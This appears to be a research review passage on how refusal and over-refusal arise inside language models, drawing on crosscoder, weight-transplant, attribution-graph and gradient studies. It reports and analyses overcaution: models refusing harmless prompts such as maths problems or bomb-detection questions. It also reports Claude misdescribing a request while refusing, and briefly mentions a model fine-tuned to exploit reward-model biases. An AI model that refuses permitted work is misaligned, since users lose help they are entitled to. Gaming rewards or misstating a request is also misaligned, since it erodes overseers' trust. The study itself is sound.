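A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once, which avoids judging a trained model by features fitted to the original. For each input it computes one set of feature strengths $f_j$, and gives each feature one direction per model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

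If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to nearly nothing while $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ stays long, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training recipe produces many false cases of this kind. The recipe penalizes the length of both directions. If a feature matters only a little to the base model, the penalty for keeping its base direction may outweigh the gain in accuracy, and the crosscoder sets that direction to zero although the feature is there. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept differently in the two models. For a request for bomb-making instructions, it might use a single feature in the chat model, but a feature for weapons and another for how-to questions in the base model. The single feature then counts as new, even though the base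 model contains the same information.

The researchers checked for such cases by measuring how much each supposedly new feature helped to reconstruct the base model's hidden states. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had labelled chat-only failed this check. A version that drops the length penalty and keeps only the most active features largely avoided both errors.

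Several of its chat-only features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to hostile remarks about a group of people but not to a question about building a bomb. Others respond to false statements, to questions about the model's own feelings, or to requests that leave out necessary information. That variety fits Joad and colleagues' finding that models have several kinds of refusal.

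A chat-only feature for harmful instructions seems to conflict with the evidence that base models already distinguish harmful requests. The explanation may be where the chat-only features are active, since about 40% of them respond mainly to template tokens. Pretraining does little to make a model gather information about the request at those tokens, so chat training could copy an existing representation of harm there, and the crosscoder would classify the copy as new. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

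The chat-only features affect what the model writes. Researchers added the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features to the base model's hidden states, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. This reduced the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's by 50% near the start of the reply. Adding the other half reduced the gap by 6%. Using the chat model's hidden states only at the template tokens worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half.

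These tests used ordinary conversations, and the base and chat models still differed more than three times as much near the start of the reply as across the whole reply. So the concentration of differences near the start that Qi and colleagues found on harmful questions is at least partly a general effect of chat training.

This crosscoder covers a single middle layer, so it can't show whether refusal features first appear earlier or later. A newer design reserves a separate set of features for each model from the start. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used this design to compare unrelated models and found a mechanism for refusing copyright requests in GPT-OSS-20B, but that comparison doesn't show what the same model was like before refusal training.

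### Where refusals wear away

Researchers have taken layer-by-layer measurements in a related case, where later training weakens refusals a model has already learned. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code, with no harmful content. Afterward, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

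The researchers compared hidden states with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which scores how similarly two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. Rotating the whole space, as fine-tuning may have done in OLMo-3-7B, leaves the score unchanged. At each layer they divided the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

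A ratio above 1 means training disturbed harmful prompts more. In the 7B model, the ratio peaked at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of 28 and was below 1 in most later layers. In the 3B model, it peaked in layers 20 to 26 of 36 and reached 2.27. Some early layers of the 3B model had ratios nearly as high, up to 2.21, but training had hardly changed the hidden states there. Those ratios come from dividing one tiny number by another, and the researchers treat them as noise.

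Probes gave similar results. After the reasoning training, a probe that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones was still 98% accurate, but a probe that predicted whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of decision, not perception. Zhao and colleagues found much the same when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. The harm probe may have relied on wording, though, because its harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. Refusals also hadn't disappeared, since both models still withheld harmful answers from about three-quarters of the prompts or more.

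A training experiment supports the view that these layers matter. The researchers repeated the reasoning training with a penalty for moving hidden states along the direction that separates refusals from compliant replies. Penalising only layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model reduced harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 held the hidden states in place there but didn't restore safety, because the movement continued in later layers. Bringing the rate back to 10.0% took a penalty on layers 19 to 32. When training can't make a change at one depth, it may make it at another, so the layers where a change appears in one model aren't necessarily the only ones where it could have happened.

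The process that weakens refusals may not be the reverse of the one that created them. The effect was also specific to these two models. When tested, none of Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B became less safe while keeping its reasoning ability.

One study does compare a model before and after it is trained to refuse, although the model also takes images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined requests to locate something in a picture for a harmful purpose. Before safety fine-tuning, the hidden states of these requests at layer 20 of the model VisionReasoner were close to those of harmless requests. Afterwards, they had moved towards the harmful group. Across the models tested, refusals of such requests rose by 76 to 90 percentage points, while over-refusal rose by only 2.3 to 3.5 points.

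The shift could reflect either a new reading of requests that the model had previously misread or a stronger tendency to refuse. The study can't distinguish between them because it measures position along a refusal direction, and its harmful reference group lies in the region associated with refusal.

### Moving trained weights into an untrained model

All these comparisons of hidden states share the problem of accumulation. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, avoid it by copying some of the weights from a safety-trained model into the version from before that training, then checking whether the hybrid refuses. Their main pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples.

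For the larger of their tests they chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the earlier one answered. Copying every weight should therefore produce close to 100 refusals of each kind. Partial copies produced these:

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
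| Everything in the first half | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLP, layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights accounted for most of the change, including most of the over-refusal. This agrees with Weng and colleagues, who found that MLP updates add more to the refusal signal than attention updates do.

The results by depth are less clear. The second half of the network mattered more in this pair, but the first half mattered more in the other pair, a safety-tuned Llama with 32 layers and Llama-3.1-8B. In that pair, copying the first half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying the second half produced 0, 2 and 0. That comparison may reflect more than refusal training, because the safety-tuned model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

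Zong and colleagues emphasise layers 8 to 11. They built hybrids by adding four layers of MLP weights at a time, always choosing the block that helped most, and those layers came first in all six searches. Two of those results are weaker evidence because a secondary count of other safe answers had to settle them. In one search no single block produced any refusals, and in the other, five of the seven blocks tied at three out of 30. Layers 8 to 11 produced only 13 of 100 refusals by themselves. They may be the best single block in these two pairs, but most of the effect also needs other layers.

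The earliest layers helped little in RealSafe. On one set of 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, copying all the MLP weights except those in layers 0 to 3 gave 24 correct refusals and 9 mistaken ones. Copying those four layers as well gave 19 and 11. With so few prompts the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that safety training acts mainly through the earliest layers.

Mistaken refusals depended on having trained weights in both halves much more than refusals of harmful prompts did. Between them, the half-copies refused at most 11 of the 100 harmless prompts, so at least 89 of the mistaken refusals appeared only with trained weights from both halves. For harmful prompts, the corresponding minimum is 32.

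A threshold could produce that pattern. Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5, a harmful prompt starts at 4 and a harmless one at 2, and each half of the trained weights adds 2. Either half alone raises the harmful prompt to 6, so the model refuses it. The harmless prompt reaches only 4 with one half and needs both to reach 6. In that case, over-refusal would come from the combined effect of the two halves and could not be located in either one.

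Training might also change the two halves in ways that depend on each other. It could make the first half represent "kill" as more harmful and the second half act on that new representation, so that neither change would have much effect alone. Refusal counts can't separate these explanations, but the hybrids' hidden states could. If a model with only the first half trained still answered the Python question but placed it closer to the harmful group at the last token of the instruction, training would have changed how the model reads the question before the later layers turn that reading into a refusal.

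## What do traced computations inside Claude show?

Zong and colleagues found which layers contributed to refusal, but copying weights can't reveal what those layers compute. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to follow the computation, one prompt at a time, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a correct refusal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Later updates from the same team cover a mistaken refusal and a case in which the model gives wrong answers instead of refusing.

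### Following one prompt through the model

An *attribution graph* is a map of which features influenced which others while a model processed a single prompt. To build one, the researchers first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's MLP layers with 30 million features. They then held the attention patterns fixed at whatever the real model had used on that prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature *t* is a simple sum:

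$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s\to t} + e_t.$$

Here $f_s$ is how active an earlier feature is, $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to *t*, and $e_t$ is a constant plus whatever the features don't capture. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers drop the weak arrows, group features with related meanings by hand, and work backwards from one word of the reply.

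The graph describes the imitation, so each step in it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test a step, the researchers switch a group of features off or on in Claude and check whether later features and the reply change as predicted. They chose the groups before seeing the results of these tests, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are drawn from those successes.

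### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the prompt "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". It will advertise either product alone, but mixing the two produces a toxic gas. This is almost the reverse of the Python question. The harm comes from the combination and no single word is alarming, so a link from one trigger word to an apology can't explain the refusal.

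Claude usually began its refusals with "I", so the researchers traced backwards from that word. Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activated features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. Those activated a group of features for harmful requests in general, which activated features for an assistant refusing. The refusal features made "I" the likely first word. The boundaries between the last few groups were fuzzy.

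The interventions mostly supported this. Removing the chemical-danger features weakened the refusal features, and Claude wrote the advertisement, adding a warning later. Removing the harmful-requests features led it to write something closer to a public safety announcement. The second result is more informative because Claude still recognised the specific danger and wrote about it, but no longer treated the request as one to refuse. Removing the features that mark a text as a conversation between a human and an assistant also produced an immediate warning. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that Claude's later training favoured refusal so strongly that it suppressed a warning that would otherwise have been appropriate.

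The harmful-requests features are hard to classify as part of either reading the prompt or deciding whether to refuse it. They represent something about the prompt, but they are active mainly in conversations and lead directly to refusal. They often activate on the line breaks between the user's request and the reply, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the "refusal directions" found in other models may represent general harm rather than refusal, though they allow that Claude's safety training may simply have been stronger.

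### Old parts, new summary

To look beyond one prompt, the researchers estimated how strongly features are connected in general. Features for assassination, criminals and blackmail fed into a general harmful-requests feature. Across 200 harmful prompts from SorryBench, several dozen features repeatedly influenced refusals, and they fell loosely into groups with different meanings. This grouping is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding of several refusal directions.

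From this, Lindsey and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many separate kinds of harm and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general concept of a harmful request. As evidence for this order, they report that features for specific harms are active mostly in text resembling pretraining data, while features for harmful requests in general are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. They also report that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

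Neither observation directly shows when the general feature formed, because neither compares Claude with its own base model. A dictionary learns features for whatever is common in its training text. Refusals are rare in ordinary documents, so a dictionary trained on such text could miss a refusal feature that the model already has.

An old concept can look new when it becomes active on different inputs, as with Minder and colleagues' chat-only features. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and then fine-tuned to exploit those biases. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as conversations, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. The dictionary containing this feature was trained without conversations, so fine-tuning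 had apparently attached an existing concept to a new context. The harmful-requests feature could also be an old concept, especially since some open base models already have weak refusal circuits.

If Lindsey and colleagues are right about the timing, the answer lies between a changed reading and a changed decision. Let the general feature have the activity

$$g = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k f_k - \theta\Big),$$

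where pretraining supplies the specific features $f_k$, and fine-tuning sets the weights $w_k$ and the threshold θ. Suppose the Python question activates "killing" at 3 and "software" at 4. If fine-tuning gives "killing" a weight of 1, ignores "software", and sets θ to 2, then *g* is 1 and the question registers as a harmful request. Had "software" received a weight of −0.5, the sum would be 1, below the threshold, and *g* would be 0. Both specific features are correct in either case. Someone who measured only those would conclude that training had left the model's reading alone, while someone who measured *g* would conclude that training had changed it.

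No published graph traces the Python question in Claude. The closest parallel is in the open model Gemma-2-2B-it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined three harmless prompts written to be close to ones the model would refuse, including one about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium. Gemma answered all three, but each contained concepts that could push it towards refusing. In the laboratory question, one of these concepts was infectious disease, represented by a feature in the model.

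### A mistaken refusal

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a mistaken refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2025, a collection of preliminary results. The model gave sensible safety advice when asked "How do I detect a bomb?" When "bomb" was spelled out in separate letters, it refused, saying that it did not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons.

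The reply probably misdescribed the request because Claude was refusing, not because it misread "detect" as "create". On a similar harmless question, the researchers traced the word "creating" to the concept of a bomb combined with a tendency to name something Claude would refuse to do. The model had already written "I do not provide" and had to finish the sentence. When the researchers weakened the refusal features, the sentence ended with "bomb detection", the real subject, so the model did have the right subject available.

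It is still unknown why Claude began to refuse. In a related prompt with the same spelling, a bomb feature fed into the harmful-requests features, but it was even more active on the plainly worded question, which the model answered. Tracing further back led mostly to error terms. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelling resembled attempts in Claude's training data to evade refusals, in which case the refusal would be a shortcut based on format. They found no feature that confirmed this.

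The researchers also warn that feature labels can mislead when the texts used to choose them are too similar. One harmful-requests feature appeared to be specific to making bombs, but it responded almost as strongly to a question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book known for its bomb instructions, as to a request for such instructions. A student could ask that question harmlessly, so the feature may not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well as its label suggests.

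### Wrong answers instead of refusals

The original graphs held attention fixed, so they couldn't explain why a model attended to one part of a prompt and not another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph showed little more than that the letter came from the "B" in the prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. An attention head gives each earlier position, the *key*, a score that determines how much information the current position, the *query*, takes from it. Leaving out constants and errors, that score is a sum over pairs of features:

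$$\text{score} = h_q^\top W h_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i^{(q)} f_j^{(k)}\, d_i^\top W d_j,$$

where *W* is a matrix belonging to the head. Some pairs raise the score and others lower it. In multiple-choice questions, a query feature for needing an answer combined with a "correct answer" feature on the right option, which drew attention there.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues used this method on 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came after a statement that the user intended harm.

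In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model represented which option was correct. But the heads that normally select the answer were already attending to the wrong option much of the time, so the error did not come from a late layer reversing a correct choice.

The interference came from a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, it is active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, it combined with harm-detection features to lower the attention score. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature. Weakening it brought accuracy back to 93%, even when the researchers weakened it only inside certain middle-layer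 heads.

This would make the model choose wrongly if it registered the right option as more harmful than the wrong one, which might happen when the right answer would help the user do damage. Making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, which supports this explanation. Making the right option seem less harmful didn't reliably help, perhaps because the model's assessment of harm is spread over many features and layers.

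An accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance. A model that consistently picked the wrong answer to thwart the user would score near zero, so the result fits muddled attention better than a deliberate strategy. The average could still include some questions on which the model reliably withheld the answer.

In this case a refusal-related signal changed which information reached the later layers, not just the final wording. So reading a prompt and deciding whether to refuse it can't be strictly separate stages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goel and colleagues tested questions that came with explicit statements of harmful intent, not ambiguous harmless prompts. If such harmless prompts activate the same feature, over-refusal training could make some answers worse without causing a refusal that a benchmark would count.

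Unlike the March study, this one reports a comparison with the base model, which stayed at 100% accuracy when the harmful statements were added. Training after pretraining must therefore have caused the wrong answers. The researchers leave open whether that training created the "refuse and redirect" mechanism or extended one that the base model already had.

*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on LessWrong, gives a reason for caution about part of the explanation. If the options come before the question, a model can't mark the correct one as it processes them, because it hasn't yet processed the question. Yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 91.8% accurate on one set of questions when the options came first, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same attention heads contributed most in both. Models must have another way to choose answers, so the "correct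 answer" feature is an imperfect measure of Claude's knowledge. The recovery in accuracy after weakening "refuse and redirect" doesn't depend on that measure.

### A similar route in open models

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for a comparable route in nine open models from six developers, using 120 prompt pairs per model. The most detailed case is Qwen3-8B's handling of politically sensitive questions. A representation of the topic forms around layers 15 and 16, one attention head in layer 17 responds to it, and heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthen the resulting signal towards refusal. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened five of six later heads by 5% to 26%. However, replacing its output with its output on a matched ordinary prompt reduced the overall signal by only 1.1%, so much of the signal must travel by other routes.

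A stronger representation of the topic did not always mean a refusal. Qwen3-8B answered one prompt that scored 8.19 for political sensitivity and refused another that scored 7.76, so a single threshold on that score can't explain which prompts it refused.

Frank also found that the number of prompts can change which attention head seems most important. In Llama-3.2-3B, that head was in layer 13 with 16 prompts and in layer 27 with 120. Anthropic's detailed account of a correct refusal is based on a single request about cleaning products, so the broad sequence from specific dangers to a general harm feature is more likely to hold for other prompts than the exact features in that graph.

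## Why does training on harmful prompts spread refusal to harmless ones?

Traced graphs show how a trained model arrives at a refusal, but not how training produced that process. Refusal training can make a model refuse harmless prompts absent from its training data, and sometimes even prompts similar to those the data paired with helpful answers. Several papers from 2026 look for the cause in what harmful and harmless prompts have in common.

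### The harmless parts of a harmful prompt

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. The deception makes the request harmful, while "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless. But nothing in the training example marks the deception as the reason for refusing, so the model can learn to associate refusal with all three. The researchers call the harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

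A toy model shows how refusal could spread. It represents each prompt as three numbers: the first is 1 if the prompt involves deception and 0 otherwise, the second is 1 if it involves a video and 0 otherwise, and the third is always 1. The testimonial request is then (1, 1, 1), a request for help with a birthday video is (0, 1, 1), and a maths problem is (0, 0, 1). The refusal score multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If all the weights start at zero, training the model to refuse the testimonial request raises them equally. Once each weight reaches 1, the testimonial request scores 3, the birthday video 2 and the maths problem 1.

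The model has now learned to refuse requests because they mention videos. It has also become more likely to refuse any prompt, which has the same effect as lowering its refusal threshold. The numbers that describe the prompts haven't changed, so the model still reads them the same way. Training on answered maths problems would lower only the third weight. To lower the second, the training data must include answered requests about videos, which is the idea behind the remedy Xue and colleagues propose.

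To find triggers in real training data, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep only the harmless content. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the extraction. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open it and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels of similarity to the original. The first kept every element, the second could drop one, and the third could drop any number.

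The researchers then fine-tuned two models: a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had tuned not to refuse, and Llama-2-7B-Chat. A weight α set the balance between learning to refuse harmful prompts and learning to answer ordinary ones. With α at 0.2, the models refused these shares of the harmless test prompts:

| Test prompts | Llama 3 variant, before | Llama 3 variant, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
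|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Reworded, all elements kept | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Reworded, one element may go | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Reworded freely | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

With α at 1, the Llama 3 variant refused every trigger and 96% of the freest rewordings. This run provides little evidence about triggers, because the loss rewarded only refusals.

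The results at 0.2 are more useful. Rewording a trigger without changing its content barely affected the refusal rate, so the models hadn't just memorised sentences. They may still have been reacting to single words, since the closest rewording of the filing-cabinet request kept "filing cabinet", "documents" and "office". Refusals fell most when the rewording could drop whole events and objects, as the trigger account predicts. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused the freest rewordings less often than the triggers before training, but that explains only part of the difference, because its refusal rate then rose by 45 percentage points on the triggers and by 29 on the freest rewordings.

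Much of the spread was to prompts that did not resemble a trigger. In the paper's main comparison, the Llama 3 variant was trained on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Afterwards it refused 57% of everyday requests from a collection called Koala, up from 5%, and 96% of school maths problems, up from none. Maths problems have little in common with requests to steal documents, so this looks more like a general readiness to refuse, the third weight in the toy model, which favours the decision hypothesis.

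The training was also unusually strong. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the same model refused nearly every prompt, while Llama-3-8B refused 41% after Lu and colleagues trained it on refusals and a similar number of ordinary instructions. Milder training might leave a clearer difference between triggers and unrelated requests.

Xue and colleagues also compared the hidden states of requests and triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat after training with α at 1. They measured the cosine similarity between each Koala request's final-token hidden state and each trigger's, averaged over the layers from the 15th onward. Requests the model refused were closer to their 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers than requests it answered were to theirs. The researchers present this result in a plot, without numerical values.

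They interpret the triggers as anchors that draw similar requests towards refusal. But they compared hidden states from the fine-tuned model, which refused about 95% of the triggers themselves, and Zhao and colleagues had found that hidden states at the end of the prompt group by whether the model will refuse. Two prompts with no content in common could therefore look alike there because the model is about to refuse both. Comparing hidden states from before the fine-tuning would avoid this problem. If the requests the model later refused were already close to the triggers, the refusals could not have caused the similarity.

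### A test with single words

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether training can tie refusal to one word. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, each containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In every version of the training set, the replies to harmful prompts explained why the request was harmful, but the versions differed in which of these replies also opened with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". In one version, only the replies to the roughly 51 prompts containing "kill" opened this way.

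The researchers then gave each model 50 harmless prompts per word. The table shows how many the models answered. The middle column averages the four models whose stock refusals were paired with a different word.

| Word in the harmless prompt | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for another word | Stock refusals for this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
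| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

For every word, the model answered the fewest prompts when training paired the stock refusals with that word. All the models trained on the same harmful prompts, so differences in those prompts can't explain the pattern. This experiment is the most direct evidence for the shortcut hypothesis because it changes the link between a word and a refusal while keeping nearly everything else the same.

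The effect is modest, though. It ranges from 6 to 16.5 percentage points compared with the middle column, and with 50 prompts per word, 6 points is only three prompts. Most of the fall for "money" occurred whichever word the stock refusals were paired with. The model also still answered 76% of the harmless "kill" prompts after the training meant to tie "kill" to refusal, so it was evidently using the rest of the sentence too.

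Some of the refusal may also have spread because the prompts shared a subject rather than a word. Harmful and harmless questions about drugs, for example, often concern the same substances. This explanation applies less to "shoot", which showed the largest effect, because shooting a person and shooting a photograph have little in common except the verb.

A trigger word's effect can appear later in the prompt than the word itself. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found in *Which Words a Model Fears* that adding an unrelated alarming word to a harmless prompt could make recent models refuse it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the accompanying shift towards refusal appeared at the end of the prompt, not at the added word.

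### How a step on one prompt changes the reply to another

Besides sharing triggers in their text, prompts can share the weights that training adjusts. For a given prompt and reply, the *gradient* is a list with one number per weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so if two prompts have similar gradients, a step taken for one also changes the reply to the other.

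Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use this to explain why models refuse ambiguous harmless prompts even when the training data includes helpful answers to such prompts. For a harmless prompt *x*, they define a refusal margin as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer:

$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{help}} \mid x).$$

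The loss for each reply is its negative log-probability. If $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients of the two losses, the gradient of the margin is therefore $g_{\text{help}} - g_{\text{refuse}}$. Now take one training step on harmful prompts with their refusals, whose average gradient is $\bar g$. With learning rate η, the step changes the weights by $-\eta \bar g$, and for a small step the margin changes by

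$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\, \bar g \cdot (g_{\text{help}} - g_{\text{refuse}}) = \eta\, \bar g \cdot (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}).$$

The harmless prompt moves towards refusal whenever the harmful gradient is better aligned with refusing it than with answering it.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $\bar g = (1, 0)$, $g_{\text{refuse}} = (0.8, 0.1)$, $g_{\text{help}} = (0.2, 0.5)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Then $g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}} = (0.6, -0.4)$, and its dot product with $\bar g$ is 0.6. The margin rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which makes a refusal about 6% more likely relative to the helpful answer, even though the training step didn't use the harmless prompt.

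Training on a correct example may not be enough to undo this effect. With the same vectors, a step on the harmless prompt and its helpful answer changes the margin by 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.008. It would take between seven and eight such steps to undo one step on the harmful prompts.

The size of $\bar g$ also matters, and it is larger when the harmful prompts' gradients point in similar directions. If 200 gradients of length 1 are all at right angles, their average has length 0.07. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average has length 0.71. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that harmful prompts' gradients were similar and concentrated in a few directions, while harmless prompts' gradients were more scattered. The harmful prompts' gradients were also more similar to the gradients for refusing ambiguous harmless prompts than to those for answering them.

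Refusals use much the same words every time, which could make their gradients similar whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues checked this with three groups of 200 prompts, measuring how much of the gradients' total squared length lay in the ten strongest directions:

| Prompts and replies | Share in ten directions | Share after subtracting the group's average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
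| Harmless prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals nearly doubled the concentration on the same harmless prompts. Most of that increase disappeared after subtracting the average gradient, so refusals seem to contribute mainly one common direction. The harmful prompts remained more concentrated than the harmless ones, which suggests that they have an additional effect, though not necessarily because they are harmful. They may be more alike in subject and phrasing, and they kept their own refusals while the harmless prompts were given refusals at random.

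The formula only partly predicted what training did. Chen and colleagues tested it on 200 ambiguous harmless prompts in Gemma-7B-it, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They split the predicted change into a part inside the main harmful directions and a remainder outside them. For 70% to 84% of the prompts, the inside part pushed towards refusal strongly enough to outweigh any opposing remainder. But when they took a step along the average harmful gradient, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes was 0.24 to 0.37. They don't claim that this coupling is the only cause of over-refusal.

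In their own training runs, the helpful examples had a stronger effect than the harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 ambiguous prompts lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average refusal margin on new ambiguous prompts from 0.215 to −0.093. Harmful prompts can therefore push a model toward over-refusal without increasing it overall, if the rest of the data pushes hard enough the other way.

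This account doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses. The margin depends only on the probabilities of replies, and the gradient covers all the weights the developer trains. A training step could therefore raise the margin by lowering the refusal threshold, by strengthening a trigger, or by moving the model's internal representation of the harmless prompt closer to those of harmful ones.

### A similarity that training may have inherited

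Lu and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different route. They simplify the problem by considering only the first word of the reply. Let *J(x)* be the matrix showing how each weight affects the score of each possible first word, and let *p(x)* be the vector of those words' probabilities. Write $e_r$ for the vector with a 1 at the refusing word and zeros elsewhere, and $e_a$ for the corresponding vector for the answering word. For a harmless prompt *x′* and a training step on a harmful prompt *x*, Chen and colleagues' formula becomes

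$$\Delta m(x') \approx \eta\,(e_r - e_a)^\top K(x', x)\,\big(e_r - p(x)\big), \qquad K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^\top.$$

The last factor is the model's remaining error on the harmful prompt. The matrix *K* determines how much of the correction carries over to the harmless prompt. Lu and colleagues found that the size of *K*, called the coupling, was high and stable during refusal training.

In the simplest case, *K* is a number *k* times the identity matrix, and the margin changes by ηk(1 − p_r + p_a), where p_r and p_a are the probabilities that the model's reply to the harmful prompt starts with a refusing or an answering word. If the model initially answers the harmful prompt almost every time, the change is close to 2ηk. The margin changes eight times as much for a harmless prompt with a *k* of 0.8 as for one with a *k* of 0.1. Once the model almost always refuses the harmful prompt, the change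 is close to zero. On this simplified account, most of the spread happens while the model is still learning to refuse.

Refusal training can also make a model somewhat more likely to refuse everyday prompts. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability that it would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages, even though the data contained 20 times as many ordinary instructions as refusals. Like the refused maths problems, this suggests that the training makes the model more likely to refuse in general, in addition to any more specific effect.

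Lu and colleagues attribute the high coupling to pretraining rather than refusal training. That would fit the decision and shortcut hypotheses, but their choice of prompts weakens the evidence. The 25 harmful and 25 ambiguous prompts all came from XSTest, whose harmful prompts are close edits of its safe ones, while the everyday prompts came from Alpaca. Two XSTest questions could be tightly coupled because they are short and share a verb, regardless of whether the model represents them as harmful. In the base model, ambiguous prompts were also more tightly coupled to everyday prompts than everyday prompts were to one another, and perceived harm is unlikely to explain that.

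The coupling *K* between two prompts could also stay stable while the model's reading of one of them changes. The final matrix that turns hidden states into word scores contributes the dot product of the two prompts' hidden states to *K*. That product sums over thousands of dimensions, so it could stay almost constant while a harmless prompt moved a long way along the harmfulness direction. The size of *K* doesn't show which kind of reply will become more likely, since the same coupling would spread helpful answers if the training data contained those instead of refusals.

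### Clearer in the middle of the network than at the end

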